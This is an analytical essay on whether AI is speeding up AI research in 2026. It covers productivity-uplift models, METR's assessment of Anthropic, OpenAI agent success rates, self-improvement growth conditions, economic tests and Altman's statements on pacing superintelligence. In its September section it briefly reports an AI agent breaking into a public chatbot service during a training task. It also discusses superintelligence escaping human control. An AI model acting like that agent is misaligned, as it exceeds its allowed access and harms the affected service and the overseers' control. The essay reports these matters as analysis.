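Y is the amount of research, C is the amount of code, N is everything else a researcher produces, and β is the share of working time spent coding before AI. If C is multiplied by M and N stays the same, Y is multiplied by M^β. For example, if researchers spent half their time coding before AI and with AI they produce eight times as much code, their research output is multiplied by 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

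The result is sensitive to β, which Kwa set at 50% because that was roughly the median value that people he asked found reasonable. If β is 30% of the time, uplift falls to 1.9, and if it is 70%, uplift rises to 4.3.

It is much less sensitive to another unknown, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra code can make up for a lack of everything else. When this elasticity is low, as with left and right shoes, more of one thing is little use without more of the other. Kwa calculated, for different elasticities, what would have to be true for code output to have risen eightfold.

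| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up needed on coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time on it as it gets easier, so an eightfold rise in output means that AI has made coding far faster and freed many hours. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on it, and a much smaller speed-up explains the same output. These effects almost cancel, so the estimated speed-up of research overall is similar in both cases. The calculation also rules out the extreme case where other work is an absolute bottleneck, because code output could then at most have doubled.

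All this assumes that a line of code is as useful as it used to be. In METR's first trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, the real increase is 4.4-fold. Kwa combined that with a model in which AI helps less with high-stakes code and got an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also be producing code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, or coding more because it has become fun. But the figure of 2.8 may also be too low, because it assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI made the rest of the job 1.3 times as productive, uplift would be 3.2. Kwa's central estimate was 2.5.

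An uplift of 2.8 would make AI progress less than 2.8 times as fast, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa used a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research is labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. Under this formula, an uplift of 2.8 speeds up research by a factor of 1.8, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of 3.5. That fits Anthropic's statement in April that AI was well short of doubling the company's overall pace.

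### METR's investigation of Anthropic

By autumn METR had much better evidence. From 12 August to 29 October 2026 its staff examined Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, computing budgets, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Most of the staff who worked on it thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

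The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. According to passages quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the score had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The index is roughly logarithmic, so a steady rise means exponential growth, and a rise twice as fast means that models double their abilities in about half the time.

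Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the scores are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, attributed much of the publicly visible acceleration to Anthropic catching up with its rivals. A company that is behind can improve quickly by adopting methods that others have shown to work. METR listed Anthropic's unusually slow early growth among the reasons its estimate might be too high. But catching up explains less once a company is at the front, and much of the case for acceleration depends on unreleased models that Anthropic trained between July and October 2026.

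METR was confident that training compute hadn't been growing faster than before, which removes the most obvious alternative explanation for the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, and AI multiplied that by about 1.7. If the pace rose only 1.3-fold, the same 80% share would put AI's multiplier at about 1.2.

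Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything non-public, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster. He also wrote, "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much," in the same statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced.

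Anthropic's public statements were, if anything, more cautious than its internal estimates. Its August risk report described the speed-up from AI as considerable but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) described the private version of the report, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. Exaggeration to help Anthropic's share listing is an unlikely explanation for the finding, because a company trying to impress investors would have rounded 1.97 up.

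Anthropic's employees reported far larger gains. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. The polls have the weaknesses of all self-reports, and METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

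In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra thought the twelvefold figure might nevertheless be about right. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation. Progress comes from both better software and growth in training compute, and the growth in compute hadn't sped up. To double the overall pace, software would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If researchers and computing power for experiments matter equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more help every month. Cotra estimated a gain of roughly ten times and called the number very uncertain.

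Kwa's formula implies that making researchers 3.5 times as productive is enough to double the pace of progress, while Cotra calculates that it takes about a tenfold gain. Cotra drew an alarming conclusion, because researchers who are already ten times as productive might soon be far more so, and a naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. But the larger number is also evidence for the sceptics. If a tenfold gain in labour has only doubled the rate of progress, other things are holding research back severely, and the next tenfold gain will speed up progress less than its size suggests.

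### How much of its research OpenAI's agents can do

OpenAI measured how often its agents finish research tasks without help. In September, when OpenAI met its research-intern target, its *Research acceleration* (2026) warned that the overall pace of progress probably wouldn't rise as fast as its figures for agent use. OpenAI's update of 18 November, which has the same main title, *Research acceleration*, estimated that between March and October the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reported that some of this increase may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate.

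An agent that fails on most tasks can still save time if its work is quick to check. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and a researcher needs twenty minutes to brief an agent and inspect the result. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time, as in October, and the researcher does the rest by hand, the average task takes just under two hours, a speed-up of about 1.5. At March's success rate of 23%, the speed-up would have been about 1.1. But if checking takes an hour, the speed-up at October's rate also falls to about 1.1. OpenAI's researchers complained that agents produce "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone runs it at scale.

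Agents' success rates varied widely by task. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Between August and October, they completed 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analysis tasks, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Handing over the monitoring saves researchers some attention, but they still have to decide what to train.

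People still had almost all the important ideas. Researchers working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, credited humans with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the update, some described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said Codex had identified key insights, and another said their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still named only human ideas. These are a few people's recollections of two models released about two months apart, so they can't establish a trend. But they describe a small, early form of the step Good's argument depends on, in which a machine contributes to the design of its successor.

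Use of the agents was growing faster than their success rate. The median researcher's daily usage reached $2,400 at OpenAI's list prices in October, up from $600 in mid-August. At the October rate, 250 working days of usage would come to $600,000 a year. In a poll of 28 researchers, 27 said they would rather have the latest internal model than a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024.

OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These answers allow a rough estimate of researcher uplift. If a team with agents and 60% of its staff gets as much done as the full team without agents, then agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. Applying Kwa's weights to the answer about computing power gives about 1.3. Both are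 far below the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. People may understate what they would trade when it means losing colleagues, and the question covered only three months, too short for some research to suffer. But it is harder to exaggerate when choosing what to give up than when estimating one's own productivity, and these answers suggest that agents are useful but have not transformed the laboratory's work.

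### Fifteen minutes or three hours?

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post on the economics writer Noah Smith's blog, Naam used OpenAI's September data to argue that AI was nowhere near doing research alone. The post's central figure is an 80% time horizon of about 15 minutes, meaning that OpenAI's models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about that long. Even on shorter tasks, the models succeeded unaided only 86% of the time. Naam later found an even shorter horizon at Google, about nine minutes. By contrast, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about three hours on METR's test tasks.

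Part of the gap comes from how METR built its test. The tasks must be ones a computer can grade, which excludes much of the messiness of real work, and METR timed people with general programming skill. An expert in the relevant code might finish up to ten times as fast, so a "three-hour" task might take that expert twenty minutes. Naam's comparison is therefore a good reason not to read METR's horizon as the length of research project an AI can complete.

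The 15-minute figure also depends on the success threshold. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, so their horizon at 50% reliability was around two or three hours. Which figure is relevant depends on the claim. An AI running a laboratory without people would have to complete many tasks in a row. At 86% reliability per task, it would complete twenty in a row about 5% of the time, unless it noticed and corrected its mistakes. An AI that succeeds on 46% of three-hour tasks may be reliable enough to speed up researchers who are there to catch its mistakes. Naam's data are strong evidence that OpenAI hadn't automated its research, but they don't conflict with METR's finding, which is mostly about AI as an assistant.

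Naam had also argued in September that there was no sign yet of faster AI progress. The METR report, published two months later, is evidence against his claim, at least for one company and for tasks with clear answers.

### The condition for runaway growth

A doubled pace could be part of an intelligence explosion or a single step up to a faster but steady rate. Which one it is depends on how research results affect the pace of further research. Suppose AI does all the research and the company buys no more chips, so better software is the only source of growth. If an improvement halves the computing power that an AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many researchers.

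Let R be all the research done so far, and S the quality of the software, measured by how much work it gets out of a fixed number of chips. Suppose that each doubling of R produces r doublings of S, so that S = R^r. Since AI does the research, the amount added each year is proportional to S:

dR/dt = k·R^r

Dividing by R gives the relative growth rate, k·R^(r−1), which rises as research accumulates if r is above one and falls if r is below one. Runaway growth therefore requires each doubling of research effort to yield more than one doubling of software capability. This is the same condition as in the general growth equation, where the exponent e must be above zero.

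The table assumes that the first doubling of R takes a year.

| r | Time for each later doubling of research | Software after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer than the one before | about 5 times as good |
| 1 | the same | about 1,000 times as good |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter than the one before | infinite after about 7.7 years |

Small differences in r matter a great deal, and nobody knows its value well. Naam estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times as strong as it appears in current data just to sustain itself. If that estimate is read as a value of r, it puts r between 0.1 and 0.2, and automated research would slow down almost from the start. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a model of recursive self-improvement. According to Smith's summary in Noahpinion, they found that each unit of AI progress had become more expensive and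 that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find.

Ideas get harder to find in every row of the table, because each further improvement in software by the same factor requires the total amount of research to multiply again. Diminishing returns are therefore consistent with an r of either 0.5 or 1.2.

Estimating r from history is difficult because companies were hiring people, buying chips and improving their tools all at once. Naam reports that Garicano and Imas found that faster growth in spending and other inputs explained much of the recent acceleration, but left open how much was due to AI. This is compatible with METR's finding, which ruled out only faster growth in the computing power used for training. Anthropic could still have been spending more on staff or experiments. METR had better data on one company, including its headcount, but couldn't publish the analysis.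 Others can check the economists' conclusion, though it depends on what companies disclose.

### Computing power as the bottleneck

The imaginary laboratory leaves out the need for experiments, which require chips. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend most of their time waiting to use them.

Using Kwa's weights, research is labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. If computing power is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers increases research only by a factor of about 1.5. The annual addition to R is then proportional to S^0.55, and runaway growth requires an r above 1.8. With Cotra's equal weights, it requires an r above 2. An r of 1.2, which would have led to an explosion in less than eight years, would no longer be enough.

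But better software also lets a laboratory run more experiments on its existing chips. If a new training method gets the same result with half the computing power, the laboratory can run twice as many. To the extent that this happens, the requirement falls back towards one. It wouldn't happen if the important discoveries came only from the largest training runs, because a company makes those as large as it can afford however efficient its methods are. The most important unknown in the argument is probably how far small experiments can replace large ones.

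In Zvi's quotations from the report, METR found no sign that a shortage of computing power for training or experiments, data, or new methods would prevent further progress at Anthropic in the following twelve months. METR added that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information, and that it wasn't confident in its current view. Anthropic redacted the analysis. OpenAI was more cautious. Help Net Security reported in September that OpenAI had named computing power as a constraint that could become more important as others eased.

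Hardware isn't fixed in practice either. According to Kwa, computing power was tripling every year in mid-2026, which with these weights multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year even if AI contributes nothing. This makes fast progress likely, whatever the value of r, for as long as companies can pay for that growth in computing power.

### Is AI research like mathematics?

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes in Noahpinion, argued that AI would soon advance in AI research the way it had in mathematics. Within about three years, models had gone from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably to solving one of mathematics' most famous open problems in 88 hours. Patel thought this happened because mathematicians can check answers, which lets developers give an AI thousands of rounds of practice. In his view, AI research can be checked too, because developers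 can test whether a new training method produces a better model. Much of the work also consists of trying many plausible ideas and connecting methods from neighbouring fields, which AI does with great persistence.

Patel expected the effect to be enormous once AI matched the best human researchers. Current AIs work about ten times as fast as people and can work through nights and weekends, so Patel estimated that each automated researcher would do roughly fifty times as much in a week as a human.

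The comparison holds for training. Nobody has shown that choosing a promising experiment is a different kind of skill from choosing a promising line of proof, and people said for years that mathematics needed insight that machines lacked. One OpenAI researcher had "no confidence" that humans would keep their lead in ideas for much longer.

The comparison between mathematics and AI research is weaker when it comes to the time and computing power needed to test results. A computer can check a proof in minutes, but finding out whether a training method works at full scale may take weeks and thousands of chips. An AI mathematician working fifty times as fast as a person can produce about fifty times as many proofs. In AI research, with Kwa's weights, fifty times the labour and no more computing power gives only about 8.6 times the research. That would still be a far larger acceleration than anything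 METR found in 2026.

OpenAI's figures also suggest that being able to check an answer isn't enough. Engineers can easily measure whether the code for running a finished model works and how fast it is, yet this was among the tasks agents did worst on. The agents may not have had enough practice on OpenAI's own systems, in which case Patel would expect the 25% to rise quickly. If it stays low while scores on public tests keep climbing, that would be evidence against the analogy with mathematics.

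### Would an explosion look different?

Smith set out both sides but doubted that the answer mattered as much as people in San Francisco believed. He wrote that three years of what everyone calls steady progress had taken AI from failing at arithmetic to solving problems that no human mathematician had been able to solve. If that progress continued, AI would exceed people in most domains within a fairly small number of years and look godlike within a lifetime. It wasn't obvious to him why an intelligence explosion would be more dangerous than this, or even distinguishable from it.

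Smith similarly doubted that smoothly improving AI would raise economic output smoothly. Economists can easily write down a model in which it does, but other technologies haven't worked that way. Electric power and computer-controlled machines did little for a given industry until they became worth adopting, then raised its productivity quickly before the effect ran out. Each produced what Smith called "little local Singularities". On this view, someone in an industry that AI had just transformed would experience a sudden change even if AI was improving at a constant rate, and someone elsewhere might notice nothing during an intelligence explosion.

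Smith is right that the difference between the two kinds of progress is hard to see in daily life. But it would become visible if investment slowed. Steady progress has so far depended on companies tripling their computing power every year, and if investors stopped paying for that, progress would slow within a few years. If research were fully automated and r were far enough above one to overcome the computing bottleneck, progress would keep accelerating on the chips already installed.

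## August to December 2026: how Altman's position changed

Altman's July remark came between two admissions that AI was changing the economy more slowly than he had expected. He made the first in May 2026, speaking by video to a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. He said he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and that his "intuitions were just off", according to TechRadar's *'I'm delighted to be wrong about this'*. He still thought OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology.

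A personal experiment had helped change his mind. He let an AI answer his Slack messages and emails under the name "Sam's AI", but pulled back almost immediately because he didn't want to give up dealing with people. This is weak evidence about entry-level jobs, because people who write to a chief executive want that person's attention, whereas someone asking a company for a refund may not care who replies.

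Altman made the second admission on 23 August, in an interview with the podcaster David Senra. He said that "the economy just has so much inertia", because people keep buying from the same companies and using the same tools. He was grateful for this, since it would make the transition "smoother and slower", but thought "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Admits It’s Going to Take a Long Time* called this a camouflaged sales pitch, because it fits the reassuring story he had told in *The Gentle Singularity*.

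His two explanations have different consequences for jobs. Jobs that survive because people value human contact may last however capable AI becomes, but those that survive because customers and employers are slow to change will only be lost later. Altman's example of slow change was people who kept visiting Blockbuster, the video rental chain, after Netflix started sending DVDs by post. Blockbuster went bankrupt thirteen years after Netflix was founded, so the comparison supports a slower transition, but not a smooth one for Blockbuster's staff.

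### Many users, few measurable effects

Business surveys mostly support Altman's point about inertia. The US Census Bureau sends a questionnaire to 200,000 firms every two weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The share of firms that said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025. The bureau then began asking about use in any part of the business, which raised the figure to about 18%. By the end of October 2026 it was 24.2%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*.

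That figure may be slightly too low, because 13.9% of firms didn't know whether they used AI, up from 9.6% in the previous survey. The bureau had changed the wording of its questions to comply with President Trump's order that federal agencies call the technology "Super Intelligence", though nobody has shown that the new name caused the confusion. AI use was much higher than average among firms with at least 250 employees (40.7%) and in computing and publishing (above 60%), according to UA.News' *Банк Goldman Sachs оцінив перевищення тренду зайнятості на дата-центрах у 319 тис*.

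In the winter of 2025–26 the bureau also asked how AI had affected each firm's total employment over six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 95.7% of firms saw no change, 2.3% saw an increase and 2.0% a decrease. The 95.7% figure is less decisive than it sounds, because most of these firms weren't using AI. If all the firms that reported a change were among the 18% or so that used it, about a quarter of users saw a change in employment due to AI, and slightly more of them grew than shrank.

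The consulting firm McKinsey found much wider use of AI but the same shortage of results. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June, many of them at large companies. 89% said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function, and 80% said it had made them personally more productive. But only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same share as a year earlier. One in five said the cost of running AI was holding back its use.

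McKinsey's respondents had made the same mistake about jobs as Altman. In 2025, 32% expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year, but only about half that share reported a reduction a year later. In 2026, the share expecting a reduction in the coming year still rose to 39%.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found even less impact. Nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year. The executives answered before AI agents became part of daily work even at OpenAI, so their answers are better evidence about chatbots than about agents.

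Layoffs that employers blame on AI have been a small part of the total. The bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such layoffs announced between May 2023 and October 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the 1.6 million people US employers laid off or discharged in September 2026. Goldman's count leaves out companies that stopped hiring, which is how entry-level jobs would most likely disappear. Goldman's model put the net loss in June at about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI was affecting.

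### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

A singularity in the accelerating-change sense should eventually appear in national statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2021) worked out what to look for. He starts from the possibility that companies might come to substitute computers for workers easily. Companies can increase the number of computers much faster than a population can grow, so an economy that runs mainly on computers can grow faster than one that runs mainly on people.

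For a rough calculation, suppose capital (machines, buildings and software) grows by 5% a year and hours worked by 0.4%. Without improvements in technology, output grows at the average of these two rates, weighted by the shares of income that capital and labour receive. If capital receives 47% of income, output grows by about 2.6% a year. If its share rises to 90%, output grows by about 4.5%. Companies can then spend some of the extra output on more machines, which makes capital grow faster too.

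Nordhaus derived six tests from this reasoning. As a singularity approaches, productivity growth should accelerate, and capital's share of income should climb towards 100%. Capital goods should become much cheaper, and the stock of capital should grow faster than output. Computers and software should make up a growing share of that stock. Wages should also rise at an increasing rate, because each worker would have more and more machines to work with. Nordhaus applied the tests to American data from before ChatGPT and concluded that no singularity was near. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives his result as no singularity before 2100.

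Productivity is the easiest of the six to update. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). That is how much it would grow in a year if the quarter's pace continued. The actual rise in the quarter was about 0.9%, and growth varies a good deal from quarter to quarter.

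Over longer periods, productivity growth slowed rather than accelerated, while AI improved greatly. Productivity rose by 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, according to Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, a Polish report on the same release, and by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

Output per hour has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. At the newer rate it doubles in about 32 years instead of 47. That is a real improvement, but the period began three years before ChatGPT. The Greek site Newmoney also points out that 2.2% is the average since 1947, so on Nordhaus's first test the American economy of 2026 looks like that of the past eighty years.

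The second test looks slightly better for Altman. Labour's share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Nordhaus said to look for a fall, but a larger one. At half a percentage point a year, the share would take more than a century to reach zero. Nordhaus's wage test also counts against Altman. Real hourly pay rose by only 1.0% over the year, less than half as fast as productivity, which is one reason labour's share is falling.

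AI is easiest to see in investment. Goldman estimates that American spending on AI equipment is running $697 billion above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1% of GDP. This spending should raise the share of computers in the capital stock, as the fifth test requires, but the estimate doesn't measure what companies get out of AI.

One objection is that the tests are bound to be late. If AI can improve itself only after passing some threshold, statistics from before the threshold will show no sign of it. This objection defends Altman's claim well in the self-improvement sense, but less well in the gradual sense, because his feedback loops depend on revenue and robots, which would have to show up in the economy. His remarks about inertia explain why they haven't yet.

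### September: "unknown waters"

Ten days after Senra released the interview, Altman was talking mainly about danger. At a G20 innovation summit in North Carolina, shortly before OpenAI released Astra, he told Axios that the models were becoming superhuman in many capabilities and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". He expected OpenAI to be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety" from then on. But he didn't want to sound "too doomer", and said that everything had "gone quite well so far", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren*.

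Altman's interview with Fortune on 11 September came two days after an Anthropic researcher resigned over fears that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Altman called a 10% chance of this unacceptable, but he wasn't offering 10% as his own estimate. He said he didn't know how anyone could estimate the risk, and that companies had the same duty "whether it's 10 or eight or six", according to Prothom Alo's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk “unacceptable”* (2026).

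Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026, because with so much happening in AI safety it would be "an ill-advised moment". Safety may not have been the only reason. Prothom Alo notes that The New York Times had reported in June, before the Hugging Face incident, that OpenAI was considering waiting until 2027. SpaceX's newly listed shares were falling at the time. If OpenAI already had financial reasons to wait, Altman gave up little by citing safety.

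The day after the interview, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower progress. Altman replied on X that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks.

OpenAI says it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost". Fortune had reported in August that OpenAI stopped training for two weeks at an earlier point, after the Hugging Face break-in. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), drawing on TechCrunch reporting, links the September pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an AI agent got into a public chatbot service during a training task. It also says that Anthropic delayed pretraining new advanced models by six weeks, which Anthropic says was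 unrelated to any incident.

A pause is a bigger sacrifice for a company than a speech, so it is better evidence that Altman meant what he said. But it is hard to judge how big a sacrifice this one was. OpenAI didn't say in its statement how long the pause lasted, and it released Astra in September and an improved version on 18 November. Customers could not have noticed that anything had stopped. If OpenAI paused in response to specific security failures, that was sensible, like an airline grounding planes after finding a fault, but it falls short of a decision to slow progress in general.

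### A limit on superintelligence

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI companies agree on "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", because even a perfectly aligned AI might escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. They also proposed a series of capability thresholds, which a developer could cross only after showing it had enough safeguards. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

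They wanted to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text it hasn't seen. A lower value means better predictions. A perplexity of two means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for this measure eight days earlier in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He published the logarithm of perplexity for successive OpenAI models, measured mainly on the company's own code. The table adds the perplexity itself, assuming he used natural logarithms, as AI researchers usually do.

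| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki says came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Models still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

Pachocki argues that large new abilities have appeared along with these seemingly tiny differences. No text is perfectly predictable, so perplexity has a minimum, but nobody knows what it is. He expects that as models approach it, ever smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to ever larger gains in intelligence. This makes a safe limit hard to set, since a small error in the number could greatly change how capable a model it allows.

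A more serious problem is that perplexity covers only pretraining. Reasoning makes a model far more capable but leaves its perplexity unchanged, as Pachocki acknowledges. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. An industry limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI achieved up to the end of 2025. Altman and Brockman partly allow for this by saying companies should use perplexity alongside other evaluations.

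Companies also test on different texts and divide them into pieces differently, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Microsoft's AI chief made this objection, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. That is true but matters less here, because Pachocki wants to track models' capabilities, and a capable model can still be wrong or dishonest.

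InfoCom reports that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's scores. Pachocki didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should apply, and Altman and Brockman didn't say who would enforce it. In an X post that NDTV Profit (2026) reproduced, Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. He wrote that it was not a natural position for him to be excited about: "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more."

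The next day, at a conference held by Amazon's cloud computing business, which sells OpenAI's models, Altman again predicted acceleration. He said that progress had sped up in 2026 and would speed up again in 2027, and that by the end of that year what people expect AI to do "will just have totally changed". He also said that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026).

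### The case that Altman is consistent

The December prediction is consistent with the call for pacing. If AI could make progress three times as fast in 2027 as in 2026, and companies agreed to hold it to twice as fast, progress would still accelerate while companies paced it. Pachocki seems to have something like this in mind. He thinks AI could produce a large number of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that safety research probably won't move fast enough to let companies use all of them.

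The August remarks are also compatible with the rest, because they were about how quickly people adopt a technology, not how quickly it improves. A company can double the abilities of its models in a year even if most of its potential customers don't change anything in that time.

The idea of slowing down wasn't new either. Altman had suggested safeguards for self-improving software in 2015. In 2023 he, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that people should set the limits on superintelligent systems democratically, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. Das (2025) reports in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI* that the company had already raised the question of slowing development to study systems capable of recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's new steps in the autumn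 of 2026 were to stop some training and propose something to measure.

Pacing is also compatible with the gradual sense of "singularity". Altman told Senra that "society and the model will evolve together", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), and people who take part in a process can try to slow it. The self-improvement sense allows for pacing too, since a decision to hold back is one of Chalmers's defeaters.

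The unpredictability sense is much harder to reconcile with pacing, because nobody can sensibly plan a series of thresholds for a future they can't foresee. But stopping doesn't require foresight. Pachocki says he doesn't know what abilities will appear at the next level of perplexity, yet he thinks companies can choose when to reach it. The November proposal treats something close to Vinge's singularity as a future danger that people can still avoid. Altman therefore can't have meant in July that the world was already in that kind of singularity, unless he changed his mind over the next four months.

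It is uncertain whether companies can control the pace of AI development. OpenAI has shown that it can stop for a while, but not that its competitors would stop too. Altman and Brockman complain that they make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories have similar standards.

Altman's November request for common limits on what any company may build is harder to reconcile with his July warning against trading liberty for safety. He could answer that the limits restrict developers, not users, and are meant to keep authority in human hands. But someone has to decide how intelligent AI may become and stop anyone who goes further, which will give them a great deal of power. Altman and Brockman say that society must decide, but they don't say how.

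### Has the word lost its content?

Altman's statements can be defended as consistent largely because his definition of "singularity" is so easy to meet. He said in May that AI had eliminated fewer jobs than he expected, in July that the world was in the singularity, and in August that everyone had been too ambitious about timelines. It is hard to say what economic news would count against a singularity if an economy that keeps falling short of his expectations does not.

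The word "singularity" also doesn't imply safety or danger. In July Altman expected the singularity to be hugely positive, and by September he was discussing how to avoid extinction, but either outcome would be consistent with his use of the word. Nor does the word pick out a date, since he had already said in 2017 and 2025 that the process was under way. Listeners who heard him say "This is the moment" in July 2026 therefore learned nothing about what had happened since those earlier statements.

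Like Altman, some American businesses stretch such words. Most of those that tell the Census Bureau they use "Super Intelligence" mean a chatbot or something similar. Researchers had used "superintelligence" for something far more capable, and now need another word for it when they talk to the government.

Altman's use of "singularity" has some meaning, because he would be wrong if AI stopped helping researchers build better AI, or if investors stopped paying for data centres and revenue couldn't cover the cost. But "AI is helping to improve AI, and companies are investing heavily in it" makes the same claim without suggesting that the world passed a threshold in July.

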